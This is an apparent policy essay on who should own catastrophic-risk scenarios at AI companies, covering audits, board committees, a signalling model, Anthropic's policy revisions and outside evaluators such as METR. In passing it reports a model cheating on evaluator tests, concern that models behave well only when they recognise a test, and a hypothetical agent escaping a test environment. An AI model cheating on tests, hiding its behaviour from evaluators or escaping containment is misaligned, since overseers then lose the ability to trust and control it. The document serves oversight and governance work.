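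A mixed team can restrict the most sensitive material to employees, but then the outside specialists partly depend on what those employees tell them. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, for example, METR relied mainly on the company's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and didn't directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence, according to Gomez and colleagues.

Companies in other industries usually audit their high-risk areas once a year. At an AI company, the findings could be two or three models out of date by the next audit. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take a lot of time from the people who do the safety work. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest quarterly audits only for the highest risks and for the period after a serious incident. They also describe rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks and give only limited assurance.

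Even a rapid review would take too long in the example, where the company has three weeks left. A sample audit plan in the paper allows 100 days to examine one set of cyber tests. If those are days of one person's work, five auditors would need four weeks. So auditors can't be expected to clear every scenario before a release. They can test the process between releases and examine past scenarios in depth. They can also leave automatic checks running, such as an alert when somebody deletes a draft. However, Gomez and colleagues consider continuous auditing the least mature option and note that the software itself needs oversight.

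### What auditors can see

Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information they need. At an AI company, that could include the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. Gomez and colleagues sort information into four levels by sensitivity. The table applies those levels to the escape scenario, assuming an auditor at each level can also see everything in the rows above.

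| Level of information | Security cost | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Low, mostly embarrassment if it leaks | Only the head of product had to approve the scenario | Whether staff followed the policy |
| Procedural: written procedures, system documents, test methods | Moderate, since it could help an attacker get round the safeguards | Both safeguards were designed to use the same logging service | An exception that somebody granted ten days before the release |
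| Operational: interviews, incident records, internal messages | Medium to high, since it reveals weak points and workarounds | The head of product asked for the hospital to be removed, and an engineer objected | Whether the agent actually reached the internet |
| Technical: system logs, code, evaluation results, model weights | Highest, since a leak could itself enable a catastrophe | The logs show an outgoing connection, or the company released a different version from the one it tested | An escape route that nobody tried, or a conversation that nobody recorded or admits to |

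The drafts probably count as operational information, because they show what people did rather than what the procedure required. An auditor doesn't need the model weights to find out who removed the hospital. Companies have good reasons to restrict access to weights, but those reasons don't justify withholding drafts and messages.

Auditors need some technical information to check the evidence behind a scenario, and Gomez and colleagues describe ways to provide it more safely. In a "clean room", auditors work on computers with no connection to outside networks and can't copy anything out. The company can also limit how long they have access and how many queries they make. OpenAI set such limits when it let Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, read the hidden reasoning of two of its models.

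If the company still refuses access, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusion. A director who reads a limited assurance report should ask what the auditors were not allowed to see.

### Staff who saw a scenario weakened

An engineer may know that a hospital was removed from a scenario without good reason long before an auditor compares the drafts. Schuett suggests that internal audit could be a confidential contact for such employees. Auditors don't answer to the engineer's managers and can take the case to the board. They also work for the company, so the engineer can show them dangerous technical details without leaking anything. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit doesn't typically do this.

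Confidentiality is hard to keep in a small team. If only three people saw the draft that included the hospital, an auditor who asks about the hospital almost reveals who reported the change. The company can reduce this risk by having auditors routinely compare the drafts of every serious scenario. An auditor could then ask about the change without revealing that anyone had reported it.

The complaint may be about someone very senior. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises chief audit executives to report unethical conduct by senior managers to the board, and to tell the whole board if the concern involves its chair. But if the directors do nothing, the engineer has no one left to turn to inside the company.

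OpenAI learns of possible safety incidents partly through employee reports, but a scenario that someone has quietly weakened may not look like an incident. In late 2024, an engineer at Anthropic would have taken a complaint about such a scenario to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer was also the chief science officer, so the complaint would have been awkward to make if the research division had weakened the scenario.

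### What AI companies have disclosed

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed an internal audit function that covers catastrophic risk, although both have advertised for internal auditors. When Schuett wrote his article, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks in the industry covered company-wide governance as well as specific technical claims.

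An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, describes a team that will build internal audit "from the ground up". The auditor would cover cybersecurity, model governance and human oversight, and produce reports for executives, regulators and the board. This work could easily extend to catastrophic scenarios, but the advertisement doesn't mention them. The list of risks it shares with another OpenAI advertisement, *Operations and Compliance Audit Leader*, includes technology, finance, compliance and data, but not catastrophic scenarios.

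The cybersecurity job pays $342,000 to $380,000 plus equity in OpenAI. Equity is normal in the industry, but it gives an auditor a financial interest in successful launches, and the Institute of Internal Auditors warns that investments can create a conflict of interest. OpenAI's published governance framework currently relies on a yearly assessment of the framework and on legal and compliance reviews that check whether the company's risk functions follow the rules. The framework doesn't mention internal audit.

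Two Anthropic job advertisements are about financial reporting. The *Head of IT SOX* would check the computer controls behind the company's accounts, as required by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law passed after a series of accounting scandals. The *Head of Business Controls*, in an advertisement reposted on a job board, would do similar work on financial processes as the company prepares to sell shares to the public.

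Either company may have unpublished arrangements. If one doesn't, its board could add catastrophic scenarios to the internal audit charter, which sets out what the auditors may examine. Finding auditors who can tell whether a test environment leaks would take longer.

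## The board risk committee as owner

Risk officers and auditors need to report to somebody who can overrule the chief executive. In most companies that is the board, which usually leaves the detailed work to a risk committee. The committee has more formal power over a release than any employee, but its members spend very little time at the company.

### What directors can decide in a few meetings

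Suppose the committee in the example meets six times a year for three hours. It then has 18 hours a year to cover all the company's risks, including lawsuits and fraud. An engineer could spend longer than that on the logging service alone, so the directors can't work out for themselves how an agent would get from the test environment to a hospital. Their next meeting may also fall after the release.

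Other decisions need less technical knowledge. Once a year, before anyone drafts a scenario, directors can set a minimum severity. They might decide that every escape scenario must include an organisation where people could die, and leave the risk officer to apply the rule. A head of product would find it harder to negotiate that minimum with the whole board than with one officer.

Directors can also demand a missing scenario. Without knowing how an agent would escape, they can start a reverse stress test by asking what would have to go wrong for the company to cause deaths in a hospital. They can reject the final version of the analysis or approve it with conditions. They can hire their own advisers, such as two outside engineers for a fortnight. American law gives the audit committees of listed companies the right to do this at the company's expense, and a private AI company could write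 the same right into its committee's charter.

British banking rules require a firm to document the design and results of its reverse stress test, and its senior management or governing body must review and approve them at least once a year. Executives can therefore approve the test without the board. An AI company would do better to require the board's approval, since its executives are usually also responsible for the release date.

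Under the Basel Committee's broader 2018 principles for stress testing, banks should formally adopt objectives for their tests, make the scenarios severe enough, use the results in decisions, and regularly review and challenge the whole framework. A director can turn most of these principles into simple questions, such as which decisions the last five scenarios changed. If nobody can name one, the company is probably writing scenarios for show.

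Directors who never ask about safety can be sued. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a shareholder lawsuit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX to proceed. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, set aside no regular time for it, and had no process requiring managers to report safety problems. The judge had to accept these allegations as true at that stage. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware corporations, so their directors have the same legal duty, which requires only a good-faith effort to set up and monitor a reporting system for the company's most critical risks.

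### What a board learns from management

A reporting system is of limited use if every report comes from people who want the release to go ahead. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from an informed adviser whose interests differ from the listener's.

Let s be the severity of a scenario, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Management knows s and the board doesn't. The board chooses a response y, meaning how much delay and extra protection to order, and wants y to equal s. Management wants y to equal s − b, where b is a fixed positive amount. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between y and its own ideal. Management sends the board a message that the board can't check and that affects each side's loss only by influencing the board's choice of y.

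Exact severity reports don't stay credible. If the board believed every number and b were 0.1, management would report a severity of 0.8 as 0.7. The board would learn to add 0.1, management would start to report 0.6, and eventually the board could learn nothing from the numbers. Vague grades can stay credible because claiming a lower grade reduces the board's response by a lot, often by more than management wants.

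Suppose there are two grades, "mild" for severities below a dividing point a and "severe" for those above it. A board that hears "mild" knows only that s lies between 0 and a, so its best response is the average, a/2. If it hears "severe", its best response is (1 + a)/2. For the grades to be credible, management has to be indifferent between them when the severity is exactly a. Otherwise it would use the wrong grade for some severities close to a. Its ideal response at that point is a − b, which must therefore lie halfway between the board's two responses:

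a − b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2] = (1 + 2a)/4

Multiplying by four gives 4a − 4b = 1 + 2a, and so

a = ½ + 2b.

With b = 0.1, the dividing point is 0.7 and the board's responses are 0.35 and 0.85. At a severity of 0.7, management wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both responses. At 0.75, it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully reports "severe".

With b = 0.1, a third grade wouldn't fit. The same condition applies at every dividing point, so each grade is 4b narrower than the one below it. The lower two of three grades would be at least 0.8 and 0.4 wide, which together is more than the whole scale. With b = 0.02, neighbouring grades differ by only 0.08, and up to five fit. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between the severity and the board's response.

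| Management's bias (b) | Most grades possible | Dividing points | Board's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.36, 0.64, 0.84, 0.96 | 0.08 |

The board in this model knows about the bias and allows for it, so it isn't fooled on average. But it loses detail, mostly in the reassuring reports. With b = 0.1, "mild" covers everything from a harmless scenario to one rated 0.69, and the board responds to all of them as if they were 0.35. Before management knows how severe the next scenario will be, it would also expect to do better with a well-informed board, so even a self-interested chief executive has a reason to let directors hear from other people.

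Real directors can ask for documents and dismiss a manager who lied, which should help them learn more than the model allows. They may also do worse, because a board that didn't know about the bias and took every number at face value would always respond too mildly. Five grades is the best case for b = 0.02, since the model also allows an outcome in which the board ignores what management tells it.

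### Separate routes to the board

If the risk officer's bias is 0.02 and management's is 0.1, a committee that listens to the officer can distinguish five grades instead of two, and its typical error falls by more than half. But the officer has to speak to the committee directly. If the chief executive can edit the officer's report, the committee is in effect hearing from the chief executive and is back to two grades. The committee should therefore meet the officer regularly without executives present. It should also have the final say over the officer's pay and dismissal, because an officer whose job depends on the chief executive may come to share management's bias.

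Inviting more executives adds little if they all lean the same way. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second adviser to this kind of model. The listener learns no more from two advisers biased in the same direction than from the less biased one alone, but benefits from hearing both when their biases are opposed. A head of product and a head of research who both want the launch would therefore tell the committee little more than one of them would. The committee would probably learn more by hearing from one of them and an engineer who worries too much.

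Auditors can give the committee evidence it can check. If the logs show an outgoing connection from the test environment, the committee can confirm that fact without relying on management's account. This works only for things that leave a record. Estimating how much damage an escaped agent would do still takes judgement, and the committee needs the risk officer for that.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

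The best-known committee of this kind is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which the board set up in May 2024 with Sam Altman, the chief executive, as a member. That September Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a release until its safety concerns were resolved.

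The committee kept that power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and a nonprofit kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose September report comes from staff at two advocacy groups, the committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety practices in model development and deployment, and can require safeguards or halt a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

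Kolter has testified that the committee uses its power. In May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said that it had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. He also said that its requests for more data had delayed a model on many other occasions. This testimony was sworn, but it came from the committee's own chair, and the public doesn't know which models he meant or what the concerns were. The requests for data may matter as much as the two formal requests for delay, because they suggest that missing information can hold up a release.

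Not For Private Gain accepts that the committee has exercised its right to halt releases, but doubts that the committee can oversee the company properly. It found no public evidence that the committee has any staff, and the committee's members are all part-time directors. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board also sits on the company's board. OpenAI has until late October 2026 to name a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. The two directors it added in July serve on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI also hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

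Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. The critics think this overlooks the nonprofit's duty of oversight. But Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, and he may have been describing the normal arrangement where managers do the work and directors supervise it.

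The public doesn't know whether the committee heard about the warnings that preceded July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has given it oversight of the investigation. Not For Private Gain want the company to disclose what the committee knew before the attack and what it did in response. The committee may not have known about the warnings, since they didn't reach all of OpenAI's leaders. If managers didn't know either, questioning them more sceptically wouldn't have helped. The committee would have needed someone who could read the incident records directly.

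The power to halt releases would not have stopped an attack that began in an internal test. The agreements also cover development, so the committee could perhaps have required stronger containment. Whether it could have stopped a test depends on the unpublished contract. OpenAI could settle this in its first annual report on its mission, which is due soon. A few technical staff who answered to Kolter would help the committee more than a wider veto.

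### Anthropic's board and its Trust

At Anthropic, executives normally decide first and tell the board afterwards. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, specialists draft a Risk Report on the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

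Including the feedback is a good idea, because directors can read an objection without relying on an executive's account of it. But they get it after the decision is made, so it can change the outcome only if they are willing to reverse that decision. The policy also improves how complaints are handled. If an employee reports the Responsible Scaling Officer for breaking the policy, at least one director must now receive the report.

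Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the Trust in 2023 as five people with no financial interest in the company, who can choose and remove a share of its directors that grows over time to a majority. In the terms of Crawford and Sobel's model, the trustees have little reason to want the analysis to find that the risk is low. But they act indirectly, through their choice of directors, and replacing a director takes longer than releasing a model. Like any board, they also depend on what others tell them.

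Under changes Anthropic made in April 2026, the Trust receives regular briefings and can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, with reviewers chosen by Anthropic and approved by the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees no longer have to rely on the executives' assessment alone. They still can't appoint a reviewer whom Anthropic hasn't selected, and the reviewers may finish after the board has considered the report.

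The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report only when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Directors should look hard at it, because almost any company could make it about almost any release.

The executives' own reasoning determines whether there is a vote. They might justify a release by arguing that an escape is unlikely, or that it is likely but competitors are worse, and only the second argument has to go to the board and the Trust. An executive in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the milder scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that any substantial increase in capabilities should need the approval of both bodies. Williams and Freund similarly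 suggest in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the board should sign off on models above a certain capability level.

Capability levels have their own weakness, because Anthropic has found it hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. Directors would avoid both problems by voting on every Risk Report, and they would have time to do so at two to four reports a year.

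### The boards of Alphabet and Meta

At Google and Meta, frontier AI is one business among many. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee a search engine, a video site and a large advertising business. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind named internal councils to review its response to dangerous capabilities and gave Alphabet's board no specific role. In 2024, some shareholders proposed making the board's audit and compliance committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. The board opposed the proposal, and it failed in a vote where the company's two founders held about half the votes.

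Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, controls a majority of its votes, so he could replace the directors on a risk committee that stopped a release. A 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission reduced this problem for privacy oversight by requiring Meta to create a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses them, only a supermajority can remove them, and an outside assessor reports to them every quarter. Meta doesn't appear to have a committee with similar protection for catastrophic AI risk. It created the privacy committee because a regulator required it, which suggests that a company with a controlling shareholder may not set up such a committee voluntarily.

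### Changing the rule instead of the scenario

A board may also have to protect the rule for what happens when a scenario is scored as severe. Suppose a scenario scores 11.5, and any score above 10 delays the release. A manager who wants the release could lower the score to 10. The company could also raise the limit to 12, or keep the limit and abolish the delay. The last two changes leave the scenario untouched, so an auditor who compared drafts of the scenario would find nothing wrong.

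Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is the most disputed example. The company had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that it would pause if it had to. Williams and Freund point out that an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection.

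The new version no longer implies a general promise to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some circumstances, for example when it clearly leads its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic also introduced the Risk Reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

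Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no vote. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) didn't mention how the directors reached their decision or what the trustees advised. Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the rewrite, had advised the Responsible Scaling Officer. So the people who had to apply the old rule also drafted its replacement, which is normal for company policies but gives directors a reason to seek a second opinion.

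Mowshowitz objects that the new policy requires nothing before a release. Anthropic promises a strong argument for safety in certain cases, but decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He thinks the old levels were valuable because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it broke a promise. He also worries that a company with no commitment to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to do so.

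Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the policy change partly as a way to discourage softened findings. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to stop work, perhaps for years, if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make unreasonable calls, but he expects staff to write more honest reports when a bad result doesn't automatically trigger a penalty.

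This is a rare first-hand account of such pressure inside an AI company. It comes from someone arguing for the change, and it describes a temptation to soften an assessment but doesn't claim that anyone did. Still, it fits the earlier model of shading, in which an owner who loses nothing from a delay has no reason to understate the score.

Karnofsky also thinks a pause by one company would be a bad idea in itself, because less careful competitors would carry on, and he doesn't expect it to alarm governments. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after an expensive trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position might seem to be raising a false alarm. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure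 and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund were initially hostile to the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports.

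Karnofsky is probably right that a heavy automatic penalty distorts the assessment, at least when the assessors also bear the penalty. Anthropic could have addressed that distortion by letting the Trust decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, though this wouldn't have answered his objection to pausing unilaterally. But once a severe finding no longer stops a release automatically, somebody has to decide whether it should, which strengthens the case for giving that decision to the board. Anthropic left the decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer unless marginal risk plays a major role.

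The company has revised the policy four more times since February, and not always in the same direction. The April revision strengthened the Trust. In July Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research so that a model doesn't cross it if AI is greatly speeding up the work but overall progress is steady or slowing. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. The change also affects oversight, because crossing the threshold can trigger a compulsory outside review.

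Before voting on a new rule, a board could have the risk function apply the old and new versions to every current scenario and list the releases that would be decided differently. Directors would then see what they were permitting. A milder rule should also not apply to a model that the company is already assessing. On 14 May 2025, for example, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skills to steal a model, from the threats its next security standard had to withstand. It activated that standard for the first time later the same month. Anthropic's reason, that the dangers in question didn't depend much on a few such employees, may well have been sound, but delaying the change until after the assessment would have avoided questions about its timing.

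## Outside parties as owners

A board that doubts its executives' analysis can turn to people who don't work for them. An outsider could write the escape scenario and require the company to run it, review the company's own scenario, or work inside the company and follow the analysis as it happens. Each role requires a different amount of access and gives the company a different kind of influence over the outsider.

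### Scenarios set by a supervisor

The Federal Reserve writes scenarios for large American banks, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets. Its annual stress test centres on a "severely adverse" scenario, a hypothetical recession that specifies the paths of 28 variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment reaches 10 per cent and house prices fall by about 30 per cent. Banks submit detailed data on their loans and trading positions, and the Federal Reserve uses its own models to project each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters.

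The result normally determines how much capital a bank must hold. Roughly, the Federal Reserve takes the largest fall in the bank's capital ratio during the imaginary recession, adds a year of planned dividends, and requires a buffer equal to the total, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent. If a bank's ratio would fall by 3 percentage points and its dividends come to 0.5 points, its buffer is 3.5 per cent. If the bank could choose a milder recession that halved the fall, the total would be 2 per cent, so the buffer would drop to the 2.5 per cent minimum. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets would then need $5 billion less capital.

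The bank can't get that saving by choosing a mild scenario, because it doesn't choose the recession or the models. The Federal Reserve has also limited its own discretion. Under its published policy, unemployment in the scenario normally rises by three to five percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10 per cent. The downturn in the scenario is therefore sharpest when the real economy is doing well, which is when disaster myopia would lead people to write a mild one.

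But when every bank faces the same scenario, they can all miss the same danger. In the 2022 scenario, short-term interest rates stayed near zero, although that year the Federal Reserve raised actual rates faster than it had in decades. Silicon Valley Bank was not yet in the test, but the test probably wouldn't have exposed the bank's bet on low rates. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chair, also warned in 2013 that banks might create a "model monoculture" if they copied the supervisor's models.

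Banks can also learn to predict their stress test results. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, found that a bank's projected losses in one year were strongly correlated with its projected losses the next, even though the scenarios had changed. A bank that can predict the result can move into risks the test measures badly.

The banks have the opposite complaint, that the results swing too much and come from secret models. Their trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. In April 2025 it proposed averaging each bank's results over two years, and in October it proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on each year's scenario before using it. Michael Barr, a governor who had led its supervision of banks, opposed the October plan because he expected it to weaken the test and help banks game it. In February 2026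 the Federal Reserve finalized that year's scenario after taking comments, and froze existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments on its models.

Both sides have a point. Secrecy made the models hard for outsiders to check, but letting banks comment on draft scenarios gives them back a little of the influence the system was meant to remove.

No supervisor appears to set catastrophic scenarios for AI companies in this way, and copying the Federal Reserve would be difficult because an escape route depends on one company's network, while an unemployment rate means the same thing at every bank. An outside body could still specify how a scenario begins and ends, such as an agent loose for a long weekend and a hospital as the target, and leave the company to work out whether its safeguards would hold. The outside body would then decide the scenario's severity, which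 is the decision most vulnerable to softening. But the company would still estimate how well its own safeguards worked, whereas the Federal Reserve uses its own models instead of relying on banks' estimates.

To keep a company from preparing for just one scenario, the outside body could publish its rules on severity in advance but reveal the specific scenario only after the company has finished its safeguards.

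### The terms of Anthropic's external reviews

AI companies more often write the analysis themselves and ask an outsider to review it. Anthropic's July 2026 policy requires such a review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare that the public version omits that much, but Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

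Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not used its own power to request a review of the August 2026 report. He thought it should at least do so next time.

Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to understand how tests of a model can mislead, for example when the model only pretends to share its developer's aims. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors can't have family members, partners or housemates at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid groups whose income, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

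Reviewers receive the whole report, except anything the law prevents Anthropic from sharing. The company expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but the policy gives them no right to inspect logs, test the model or interview staff. They get the report within a week of the directors receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. In the example, the release is three weeks away, so their comments could arrive after it. Anthropic is working towards having reviewers finish before the directors consider the report, and may later require it.

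The reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. They also have to assess whether the company removed too much from the public version.

### What METR found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In February 2026 it began reviewing a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had the full report, including five passages missing from the public version. They also had a draft of the critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and answers to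 more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less satisfied with the evidence. It thought Anthropic had not looked closely enough at whether the model might behave well only when it recognised a test. The main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. METR had also caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tests, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

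METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review on 25 February, and by 3 March Anthropic had revised its report enough for METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic settled or reduced some other objections by sharing private information with METR. Readers of the public report can't judge that information, so they have to trust METR's assessment.

The same survey was central to a second dispute, over whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had asked the 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the most reassuring answer employees could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 per cent, they would all have given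 that answer.

Five employees gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the alarming answers tends to make a result milder even when everyone is honest. METR found this problem by asking for the questionnaire and the details of the follow-up.

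In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) listed the miscounted answer as a significant issue. It removed the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report, but it kept its main criticism. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. A reviewer working before release doesn't have that evidence from public use.

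This review took nine weeks from the first documents to publication, about twice the 30 days in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of both reviews of Opus 4.6. It doesn't seem to have used that right to hide criticism, and it let METR tell the public that the reviews were under way, so suppressing one would have attracted attention. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

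Companies other than Anthropic have also let METR assess their AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

In an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The public version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk.

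Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help others go faster. This is a serious reason, but the cuts mean the public again has to rely on METR.

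The estimate also matters for Anthropic's own rules. A model crosses the automated research threshold if, among other conditions, progress has doubled and automation is a plausible major cause. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands. If the company agrees with Cotra and its next Risk Report is as heavily redacted as the last one, it must get an outside review. If it disagrees, the review remains optional unless the Trust asks for one, even though an outsider familiar with the evidence thinks the threshold has been crossed.

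### Six days at OpenAI

Incident reviewers need access before records disappear. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and that OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

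The investigators had so much material to read that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in the report that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. So although the investigators were independent of OpenAI, they relied on tools whose work they had little time to check. OpenAI had also set the dates, whereas an outsider free to choose them could have started with the warnings in May.

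### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such an evaluator could read the first draft of the escape scenario, in which the agent reaches a hospital, while a reviewer who arrives at the end may see only the final version, in which the agent defaces a website.

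The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who could publish what. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publications, although both had endorsed editorial independence in September. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* also describes proposals to have company staff watch the evaluators at work and to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic disputed that this account applied to all its discussions, but said it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

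CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received office space, company computers and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has given up its veto over what they publish and can require cuts only in narrow categories agreed in advance. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR may say publicly if it finds the cuts excessive.

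Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers. In the lowest, groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier when Anthropic announced the scheme.

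OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. The table compares them with METR's position at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or some details of model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to |
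| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run at first; a broader check of monitoring depends on further agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

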